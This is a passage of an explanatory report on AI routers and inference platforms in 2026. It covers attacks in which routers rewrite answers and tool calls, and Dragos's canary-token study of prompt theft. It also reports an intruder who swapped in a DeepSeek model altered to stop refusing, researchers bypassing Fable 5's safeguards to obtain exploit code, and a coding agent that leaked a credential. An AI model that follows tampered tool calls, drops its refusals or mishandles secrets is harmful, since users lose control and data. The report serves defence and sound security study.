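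Xie and colleagues reproduced the attacks from Liu and colleagues' study on an ordinary router, where all of them succeeded, and on AEGIS, where all of them failed. Triggers make no difference to AEGIS because the operator can't alter an answer. AEGIS also hides passwords in a prompt from the operator, which the customer-side filters can't do.

The delay AEGIS adds is small compared with the second or so that a model takes to answer. It adds about 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and 3.7 of those would occur even if the same program ran outside an enclave. A 4-megabyte request, which might contain images, takes 183 milliseconds longer.

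The larger drawback is that AEGIS can't translate requests into a common format, remove personal data or keep a central log of prompts, because it passes everything through unchanged. These functions are among the main reasons organisations adopt a shared access platform. Customers could do some of this work on their own machines before sending requests, but they would then have to maintain the same rules in many places.

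Customers must also still trust several parties:

- The maker of the enclave hardware, which in the prototype is AWS. Researchers have broken other enclaves in the past.
- Whoever checks the source code. The part that handles the traffic has only 851 lines, and when Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.
- The organisations that certify the model companies' internet addresses, since a false certificate could deceive the enclave.
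- The model company, and any further router. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, which reads requests after they leave the enclave.

The operator can still observe the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns when a model sends its answer a few words at a time. The operator also chooses which account at the model company it uses for each request. If the account's owner can read stored requests, as Liu and colleagues apparently could with their leaked key, a dishonest operator might learn the prompts that way.

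Dishonest operators are unlikely to install AEGIS voluntarily. It is most useful to honest operators who want to prove their honesty, and to customers willing to refuse routers that offer no such proof.

### Answers signed by the model company

Liu and colleagues argue that the model company should sign each answer, much as mail servers sign emails to prove which domain sent them. The company would sign with a secret key, and the customer's program would check the signature with the matching public key. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool and its arguments, and a random number that the customer sent with the request. The program would refuse to execute a tool call without a valid signature. A router could not forge a signature, and the random number would prevent it from reusing an old signed answer.

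Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a version in which the model's server signs only the parts of an answer that cause actions, which should make it easier for routers to reformat the rest. They tested it with a widely used router. They estimate that about 88% of mainstream agents use a set-up in which the user supplies a key and traffic passes through a router, so many users could benefit.

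A signature on the answer alone would not reveal that a router had changed the request, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that also cover the request and can follow an answer through several routers, including format changes that the customer has agreed to accept. The records do not prove exactly which model produced the answer or that an accepted change was sensible. Someone who sees the record of a short, predictable request may also be able to work out its contents by testing guesses. Adding a random number to the request prevents this.

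Signing depends on the model companies, which may have little interest in making resold access safer, especially when the resale breaks their terms. Signing also does not stop a router from copying prompts and passwords. An enclave can prevent this at the router, but the company running the model must still read the prompt to answer it, and the 2026 prompt thefts behind OpenRouter happened at that stage.

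## Prompt theft at companies behind OpenRouter, 2026

On 19 November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos published evidence that attackers had copied prompts at three or more inference providers, in one case since mid-July. Some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting. Three days later OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to many such companies, removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Dragos's findings showed no breach at OpenRouter, whereas some of the 428 routers that Liu and colleagues tested had stolen from their own customers.

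### Where a prompt goes after OpenRouter

OpenRouter chooses an inference provider for each request and can switch to another if the first one fails. It processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Even a provider with a thousandth of that traffic would receive 25 billion tokens a day, or 2.5 million requests if the average request had 10,000 tokens.

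The chosen provider may forward the prompt to another company instead of running the model itself. A provider offering M3, for example, may resell the service of MiniMax, the Chinese company that made the model. Some requests also reach a marketplace, where the lowest-priced seller gets the work. As in the reseller chains that Liu and colleagues described, every company on the route can read the whole prompt and answer.

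*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, explains that OpenRouter's settings restrict the choice of provider to different degrees. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train models on prompts, but not those that store them. Changing the data-collection setting from "allow", the default, to "deny" also excludes providers that may store prompts. The zero data retention (ZDR) setting limits a request to endpoints that OpenRouter lists as ZDR. All three settings depend on OpenRouter having correct information about each provider.

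### A separate secret in every prompt

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) presents the study. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether a system can be broken into. From July to November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens that existed nowhere else, including web links, internet host names, passwords and AWS keys. The keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, so a thief could log in without finding anything.

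The team recorded where it had sent each token. For example, it might send one provider a prompt containing a new AWS key at 2 p.m., with zero data retention (ZDR) on. If someone logs in with that key five hours later, the team can look up the provider, request time and privacy setting, but not who along the route copied the prompt. Narrowing that down takes more evidence, such as whether the same provider also leaks prompts that reach it by another path.

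Logging in to AWS with a key from a customer's prompt is stronger evidence of theft than opening a link from one. A provider's software might open a link to check it for malware or to answer a search request, but there is hardly any innocent reason to use the key.

### Three breaches that the providers had missed

Dragos found signs of theft at three or more providers, and none of the three knew about its breach until Dragos contacted it. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the breaches in detail. In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, with about 200 AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's system.

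The attackers tested some of the stolen keys within hours. They then looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create new user accounts to keep their access. They also tried to create keys for Amazon Bedrock, which would have let them use AI models at the victim's expense. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the stolen keys. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

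The attackers probably took much more than the planted secrets. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Other providers also reported break-ins that month. NEAR AI (2026) disclosed that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on a server. On 8 November the intruder could have seen requests as the server processed them, including some in a confidential mode that NEAR AI sells to protect prompts. Many inference providers rely on the same few such programs, so one flaw could expose several of the companies behind a router.

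### Resellers and forwarded prompts

Some of the leaks needed no break-in because sellers on the marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and read the prompts they received. The sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers as administrator. Dragos did not name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter.

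One of the keys this person tried had gone through a different router, which was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

Resellers can charge very little if they use stolen keys, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many cut-price resellers do. It has seen attackers start using exposed credentials in a reseller's system within minutes, costing the owner nearly a million dollars. Prompts often contain such credentials, so a reseller who reads the logs may find more keys to sell.

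Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings evidently made no difference. This also happened when prompts went to an American provider that resold the lab's models. Dragos's post did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax.

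MiniMax confirmed on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some. It has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It found no sign that outsiders had seen prompts or answers in the requests it checked. However, a link can be sensitive on its own, since anyone with the link to a shared document can often read it.

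In another case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters, so it concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the prompt had gone to MiniMax, the link could also have come from a log of extracted links.

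### What the companies said about their own incidents

Three providers had published statements by the time OpenRouter responded. Two confirmed that an outsider had gained access. The third described data going somewhere it should not have, with no intruder, as did two companies that made statements later. The table draws on Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, and on a German blog post, *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026).

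| Company | Kind of incident | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Unauthorised access | An intruder used a leaked credential to download stored prompt samples | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | Unauthorised access | An attacker took over a server and could read requests as it processed them | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
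| Novita | Misrouting | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests on to MiniMax's own API | No dates given |
| StreamLake | Misrouting | A scheduling error may have let third parties read or keep requests | Two MiniMax endpoints before 22 October |
| MiniMax | Internal monitoring | A security system extracted and opened links | Some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes a leak of prompts that customers sent in June and July. The company had collected samples of the prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into Together's public code. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the samples downloaded from the repository included five decoys planted by security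 researchers. Together has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

Phala sells inference on attested hardware, which should keep even the operator from reading prompts. But the server the attacker took over was running in production without all of its protections. Requests for the DeepSeek model were exposed for just over 18 days, and OpenRouter customers who let the router choose a provider may never have heard of Phala.

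Dragos did not name the three breached providers in its study, and as of 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed. Neither has said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter's announcement lists notices from Together, Phala and Novita, but these do not identify the companies in either group, and OpenRouter says some affected providers have published nothing.

Companies that resell MiniMax's models had to warn their own customers. Atlas Cloud told users of three MiniMax models to treat any password or key in their prompts as exposed and to cancel it.

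### What a ZDR promise leaves out

Even if a provider keeps its ZDR promise and stores nothing, an intruder can copy every request as it arrives. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", Moore wrote. Deleting records quickly does limit the theft of older prompts, since an intruder who enters on Friday can't steal Monday's prompts if the provider has already deleted them.

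A ZDR promise can also fail when a provider forwards a request to a second company. That company must have made the same promise and know that it applies to this request. A misrouted request may reach a company that never made the promise. MiniMax's case shows that a security team can build a monitoring system that keeps part of a request even though the company has promised to keep none of it.

Customers can't easily check whether a provider stores their prompts, because the answers they get are the same either way. Contracts and audits give some assurance, but audits cover the systems a company knows about, and the three breached providers didn't know about their intruders.

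### How OpenRouter used its position

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed the three providers after its own investigations and notified all potentially affected customers. The 125 endpoints that lost ZDR status included some the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter withdrew as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of endpoints whose providers broke their promises. OpenRouter will require validation before it restores any of them, which suggests that it previously relied more on the providers' word.

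OpenRouter's response is the strongest argument for a shared router in this episode. Thousands of customers might each have needed weeks to hear of the study, work out which providers were involved and change their settings. With one decision, OpenRouter stopped sending requests with the ZDR setting to any of the 125 endpoints. It is also adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continuously, and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to others. The test prompts will come from OpenRouter, as customers' requests do, so a dishonest provider will have trouble telling them apart.

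But OpenRouter also created much of the exposure by spreading requests across providers that its customers had not picked. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, and a company's agent includes the same database password in every prompt. With one provider, the password has a 5% chance of leaking. If the router spreads the requests over ten providers, and their breaches are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A secret that appears in only one prompt has a 5% chance of leaking either way.

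Extra providers also improve availability, but most of the gain comes from the first two or three. A customer who limits the router to three chosen providers would keep nearly all of that gain and cut the chance of losing the password from 40% to 14%. Dragos also recommends choosing the providers by hand and checking that the privacy settings change where requests go.

Because OpenRouter did not name the providers it removed, only its own customers benefit from the removals. People who use the same providers directly or through another router get no warning unless the provider gives one. OpenRouter may have legal reasons for caution, and withholding names reduces the harm to any provider it removed by mistake. OpenRouter has encouraged providers to publish their own reports.

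### What a customer of one provider could have noticed

A company that buys directly from one provider sends its data through fewer companies, but that provider can still be breached. A breach at the inference provider Fireworks exposed some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking and document service (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) also lists the coding tool Cursor and the taxi company Uber among those affected.

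A direct customer can plant canary tokens too, and can more easily tell where a leak happened. If someone uses a token that went only to one provider, it leaked from that provider or a company behind it. But one customer's tests may easily miss a theft. Suppose an intruder copies traffic for two hours on each of three days. A customer who sends one decoy a day, at a random time, has a 23% chance of having at least one copied. A customer who sends one every hour is certain to have some copied.

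The thief must also use a stolen token before anyone can notice. If thieves try only 1% of the keys they take, a customer who has lost five decoys has a 5% chance of an alert, while a researcher who has lost 200 has an 87% chance. A router can run far more tests than most of its customers. Small numbers sometimes work, as in Together's case, where only five decoys were among the stolen samples.

Some damage would never trigger a canary token. Between 8 and 10 November, an intruder at the provider Prime Intellect replaced a DeepSeek model with a copy altered to stop it refusing harmful requests (Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026)). On one standard set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1. Scores on two ability tests did not change, so a customer who checked only the quality of the model's work would have noticed nothing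 for 53 hours.

A router can find this kind of substitution more easily than a direct customer can, because it can send the same question to several providers of the same model. Ten harmful prompts would have been enough to show the difference. A direct customer could run the same test but would need to know how the genuine model normally responds. A router can't compare providers when only one offers the model.

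Dragos's first choice for the most sensitive material is to run the model on one's own hardware, where no other company reads the prompts. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950, and it expects most teams to find the effort worthwhile only for such material. Its second choice is to buy directly from the company that makes the model, and its third is to use a router with hand-picked providers. It advises against reseller marketplaces altogether.

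### What the study cannot show

Dragos's results do not give a rate of theft. One breach can expose hundreds of the two million prompts at once, so the prompts are not independent tests. The count of three breached providers is a minimum, since a thief who copied prompts without touching the tokens would have left no trace. Dragos also chose widely used services, which may differ from the rest of the market.

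The method also can't track stolen text that contains no usable credentials. A thief might read a contract, sell it, use it for blackmail or train a model on it without logging in to anything. The person who took Together's samples searched them for credentials, which suggests that thieves mainly want keys, but that person may have kept the rest. A company whose prompts contain only business plans could have all of them stolen and never get an alert.

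The link tests have the opposite weakness, because they can make ordinary behaviour look like a leak. One large American provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint. That is a poor way to treat a private address, but a search system that revisits pages could do it without anyone reading the prompt.

Thieves may also adapt now that the method is public. They could test keys more slowly, or ignore AWS keys and look for information that is harder to fake. A continuous testing programme would need to keep changing its bait, and a long period without alerts would be weaker evidence of safety than before 19 November.

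### OpenRouter inside Hugging Face

On 16 November, three days before Dragos published its study, OpenRouter announced that it now powers inference on Hugging Face, so one access platform relies on another. A prompt entered on Hugging Face may go to OpenRouter and then to an inference provider, which may forward it to the company that made the model.

If Hugging Face users' requests draw on the same pool of providers, OpenRouter's removal of three providers protected them too, without their having to do anything. But their privacy settings now have to be passed on correctly by one more company, and warnings have to go through it as well. OpenRouter can notify its own customers, but if its records show only Hugging Face's account, Hugging Face has to work out which of its users sent the affected prompts.

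The arrangement also makes the two platforms less reliable as backups for each other. If a customer switches to Hugging Face because OpenRouter is down, the request may still go through OpenRouter. Before relying on the switch, the customer would need to confirm that Hugging Face can reach the model some other way.

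## Government control over which models a platform offers, 2026

OpenRouter chose to drop three providers, but governments also decide which models a platform may offer. On 27 February 2026, the US General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI platform for government staff. The models returned five weeks later, after a court ruling. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two new models from all its customers. General access returned on 1 July.

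### How a removal reaches users

When an administrator deletes a model from a shared access platform's list of available models, the platform refuses every later request for it, and the model disappears from users' menus. This is technically an ordinary configuration change, and it can spread as fast as the faulty quota policy at Google Cloud did. But the refusals are deliberate, so engineers have nothing to repair.

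Any of several parties can remove a model on its own. To use Claude Fable 5 on 11 June through Copilot, the coding assistant from the software-hosting company GitHub, an employee needed Anthropic to supply the model, GitHub to list it (GitHub, 2026), and the employer's Copilot administrator to turn it on. GitHub left it off by default for business customers because Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts for up to 30 days to detect misuse. The employer's decision affected one company, GitHub's affected every Copilot customer, and Anthropic's affected everyone on every platform. A government can act at any of these points. In February it acted as the operator of a platform, and in June it gave an order to the model company.

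### USAi and GenAI.mil

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 to let federal agencies test and use AI models at no cost, starting with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). In return, GSA handles buying and testing the models and aims to pass on its discounts (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

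GSA also controls two of the main ways to buy AI. Its Multiple Award Schedule is a list of products at negotiated prices, open to federal, state and local bodies, and had sales of over $52.5 billion in the 2025 financial year. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates government-wide discounts with individual companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The Pentagon has a separate platform, GenAI.mil, for its roughly three million military and civilian staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 the Pentagon had said it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, but not Claude. Claude had first reached the Pentagon through AWS, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).

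### Claude's removal from the federal platforms

Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. The same day, GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule. It also ended Anthropic's OneGov deal.

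Trump's directive allowed a six-month phase-out, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). An agency that had built Claude into its own systems needed that time to replace it. But GSA could remove Claude from its shared platform in a day, so people who used it there had the least warning.

The removal also affected Congress and the federal courts, which could use Claude under the same OneGov deal until GSA cancelled it. State and local governments could no longer buy Claude through the Schedule, though GSA's announcement did not bar them from buying it directly.

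Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that federal users of Claude included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where it was available throughout the nearly 10,000-person organization, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used it to plan a drive on Mars. The State Department switched to ChatGPT, and the Senate approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for its own use, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. USAi's users could switch most easily because the platform still offered the other companies' models.

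On 26 March, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from carrying out Trump's directive while the case continued. On 3 April, GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's models to its platforms, including GSA Chat, the chatbot for its own staff. Removing the models had taken less than a day, while restoring them took 35 days. Eight of those days came after the ruling, though courts often delay an injunction briefly so that the government can appeal.

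Civilian use of Claude seems to have recovered completely. In October, GSA agreed to a new OneGov deal with a 40% discount on Claude and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude, and that its government version has about eight times as many weekly users as in February. These are the seller's own figures, but the new deal shows that GSA wanted to keep Claude.

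### The Pentagon's designation in court

Separately from the removal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The law firm Taft advised in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* that contractors would have to stop using Claude for Pentagon contracts after a wind-down period and might have to certify that they had done so. A contractor whose AI traffic all passes through one gateway can block Claude with one rule and use the logs as evidence. But the gateway can't detect Claude inside software the contractor buys from someone else.

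The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, because the military might come to rely on a system that a private company could change or restrict. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public position on how the military should use AI.

The courts have so far split. The government used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in August a California court ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert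 Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Another part of the government is negotiating discounts on Anthropic's products even though one part treats the company as a security risk.

### Two models withdrawn worldwide

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block dangerous uses.

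Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After officials learned of this, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

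American users lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. One account may serve thousands of people, and a router's customers usually share the router's account.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
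| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 21:26 | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions |
| 12 June | GitHub suspends Fable 5 throughout Copilot |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock and Vercel's AI Gateway |

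A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, with no earlier warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. AWS's notice came about four hours after the order.

Outage-tracking sites had no good category for the event. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) rates it as minor, while Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) rates the same notice as major. Both list it under Northern Virginia, although it applied everywhere.

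Microsoft and Google Cloud also offered Fable 5, so a customer could have set up four sources for the same model, each in a different company's data centres. This would have been a good backup if the hardware at one of them had failed, but it gave no protection on 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew the model from all four. In the beta-factor model, β for this cause of failure was 1.

### Whether several models on one platform helped

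Customers kept access to the other Claude models and to rival companies' models on the same platforms. Switching to another model on the same platform was therefore enough, but it would not have been if the platform itself had failed. The right backup depends on whether a government decision covers some of the models or the whole platform.

| What the decision covers | Example | Backup that still works |
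|---|---|---|
| Particular models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | An older model from the same company, on the same platform |
| All of one company's models | Claude in federal agencies, February | A rival's model on the same platform |
| A whole platform | Neither 2026 decision | An account on another platform |

A gateway with a ranked list of backup models can cover the first two cases, and Vercel's *Model Fallbacks* explains how to set one up. But the gateway has to switch models when one is withdrawn. A platform may reject a request for a withdrawn model with a "not found" or "access denied" error. A gateway that switches only after a "503" error would return that rejection to the application, even with a working backup on its list. Operators can test this by requesting a model name that doesn't exist.

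There is little evidence that customers with automatic fallback did better. Ashish Dubey of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, wrote in *The Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 Ban* that applications with automatic fallback kept working while those that called the models directly broke. This is plausible, but he has an interest in the conclusion. The difference was probably small, since *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, notes that the models were three days old and most companies had not yet built them into their products.

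Fallback lists remained useful after Fable 5 returned. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to list backup models because of these blocks. A company that had tested its application with Fable 5 on 11 June could therefore get some answers from a different model in July.

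Having several models is less useful when people need a particular one. As the old OneGov deal neared its end in October, the health department planned a no-bid contract with Anthropic to keep Claude for its staff (Bruce 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). Federal staff could use other companies' models, so the department evidently did not regard those models as full substitutes.

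### Arguments for central control

The June withdrawal shows how quickly a hosted model can be recalled. If Fable 5 had really given criminals a dangerous new ability, a single order would have stopped its use on every hosted platform within hours. A model that people have already downloaded is nearly impossible to recall, because nobody can retrieve the copies.

Central control can also produce more consistent decisions. If 50 agencies each assessed every model, they would duplicate the work and reach different answers, and staff at the least careful agency would have the weakest protection. GSA can assess a model once for all of them.

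Central control also makes responsibility clear. GSA published its decision under its administrator's name, so Anthropic and the courts knew whose decision it was, and withdrawing it restored Claude to every user of the platform. If dozens of agencies had quietly dropped Claude, each decision might have needed a separate challenge. The Commerce Department was less open in June. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and the research firm Gartner noted at the time that the government had published nothing to confirm the order.

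Whether a recall is justified depends on three things: the probability p that the danger is real, the harm H that a recall would prevent, and the cost C of the disruption. The disruption happens whether or not the danger is real, so a recall is worthwhile when

p × H > C

C was unusually low in June because few companies relied on the models yet. The same order would have needed much stronger evidence if thousands of products had used the models for a year. This is a reason to act early and to test models before release, when C is even lower.

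The main dispute was over H, which counts only harm that criminals could not cause with other tools. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, and found that they could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the recall prevented almost nothing. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could check it by running the same tests. The government may have worried less about those flaws than about what else people could get from the model after bypassing its safeguards once. It did not publish an argument, so outsiders can't weigh its case against Anthropic's.

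### Arguments against it

The main objection is that a mistaken or retaliatory decision affects every user of the platform at once. The California court ruled that the government's action against Anthropic was partly retaliation. The people using Claude through USAi had no say in that dispute, and their work had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. Before USAi, the government would have had to persuade or order each agency to stop using Claude, which would have taken longer and given officials time to object.

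The government argues that any customer may choose its suppliers, and that a president should be able to set one policy for the executive branch. This argument is fair for ordinary purchasing, but weaker when the same office controls the platform, the price list and the discount, because a supplier that loses one also loses the other two. It doesn't apply to the government's action in June, when it stopped a company from selling to private customers.

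Operators also have less dramatic forms of power over suppliers, such as setting contract terms. During 2026 GSA drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to its "unbiased AI principles" and to the possibility that it would exclude open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA issued the clause around the end of September. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). A supplier that dislikes the terms can refuse them only by giving up the market that GSA controls.

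Prices create another shared dependence. The OneGov deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all due to expire at the end of September 2026, with no public plan for what would follow. GSA and the companies then extended or replaced them. If they had not, agencies used to promotional prices would have faced higher prices for three competing products in the same month.

Private platforms can have similar influence. Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the June order, although Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock and is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon lost sales from the withdrawal, so there is little reason to suspect a commercial motive. Still, a platform operator can test its suppliers' models closely and report its findings to the government. This is useful for safety, but a supplier may reasonably want to know what will happen to such a report.

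### Proposed safeguards

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a law, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, with the same rules for every company. The US system is still far from meeting these conditions. An executive order of 2 June describes early government access to new models as voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the June episode and later restrictions amount to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

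Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft has four measures:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

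The bypass behind the June order would probably have scored low on at least the first criterion. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Forrester cites, also described it as a manual process with several steps. Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, but it found them when the researchers asked it to fix the code. A published scale would let outsiders compare one decision with another. But companies that sell AI models are writing the scale, so the government would need its own testers to check their scores. The Commerce Department already has some at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards.

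Giving notice before removing a dangerous model also gives criminals time to use it. Forrester warns that the law may forbid a supplier from telling its customers that a suspension is coming. There was no comparable emergency on USAi in February, so GSA could have given its users the six months that the order allowed. It could have stopped new users from choosing Claude while existing users moved their work.

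Appeals can correct a decision but may be slow. The injunction came 27 days after GSA's announcement, whereas negotiation ended the June controls in 18 days. A company facing an emergency order may therefore find it quicker to accept the government's terms than to overturn the order in court. To address this, emergency orders could expire after two weeks unless the department publishes its reasons and renews them. Under that rule, the June order would have ended by 26 June unless the department had publicly explained and renewed it.

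Customers can protect themselves against a lawful government ban on a model by having a tested alternative that uses a different model. Reaching the same model by a route around the gateway makes sense during an outage, but could break the law after a ban. An organisation's emergency route should therefore block the same models as its gateway, or a program that switches automatically could send forbidden requests without anyone noticing.

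Forrester recommends keeping a list of every program that names a specific model, and testing replacements before they are needed. It also suggests asking software suppliers which models their products contain and how they would give notice of a change. It advises against simply moving to a European or Chinese model, which brings a different government's controls, but suggests considering foreign models as backups and running some models locally. A local copy of an openly published model protects best against sudden withdrawal because no supplier can switch it off, but this also makes it the hardest to recall if it turns out to be dangerous.

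Forrester also points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known its users' nationalities. Narrower bans would therefore require platforms to collect more personal data, and routers and software companies that resell a model would have to check their own customers too. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June avoided this by limiting access to a list of approved organisations, which works for a few hundred customers but not for a public chatbot. The identity records would be valuable to thieves, and most users would have to prove their citizenship in preparation for an order that may never be issued.
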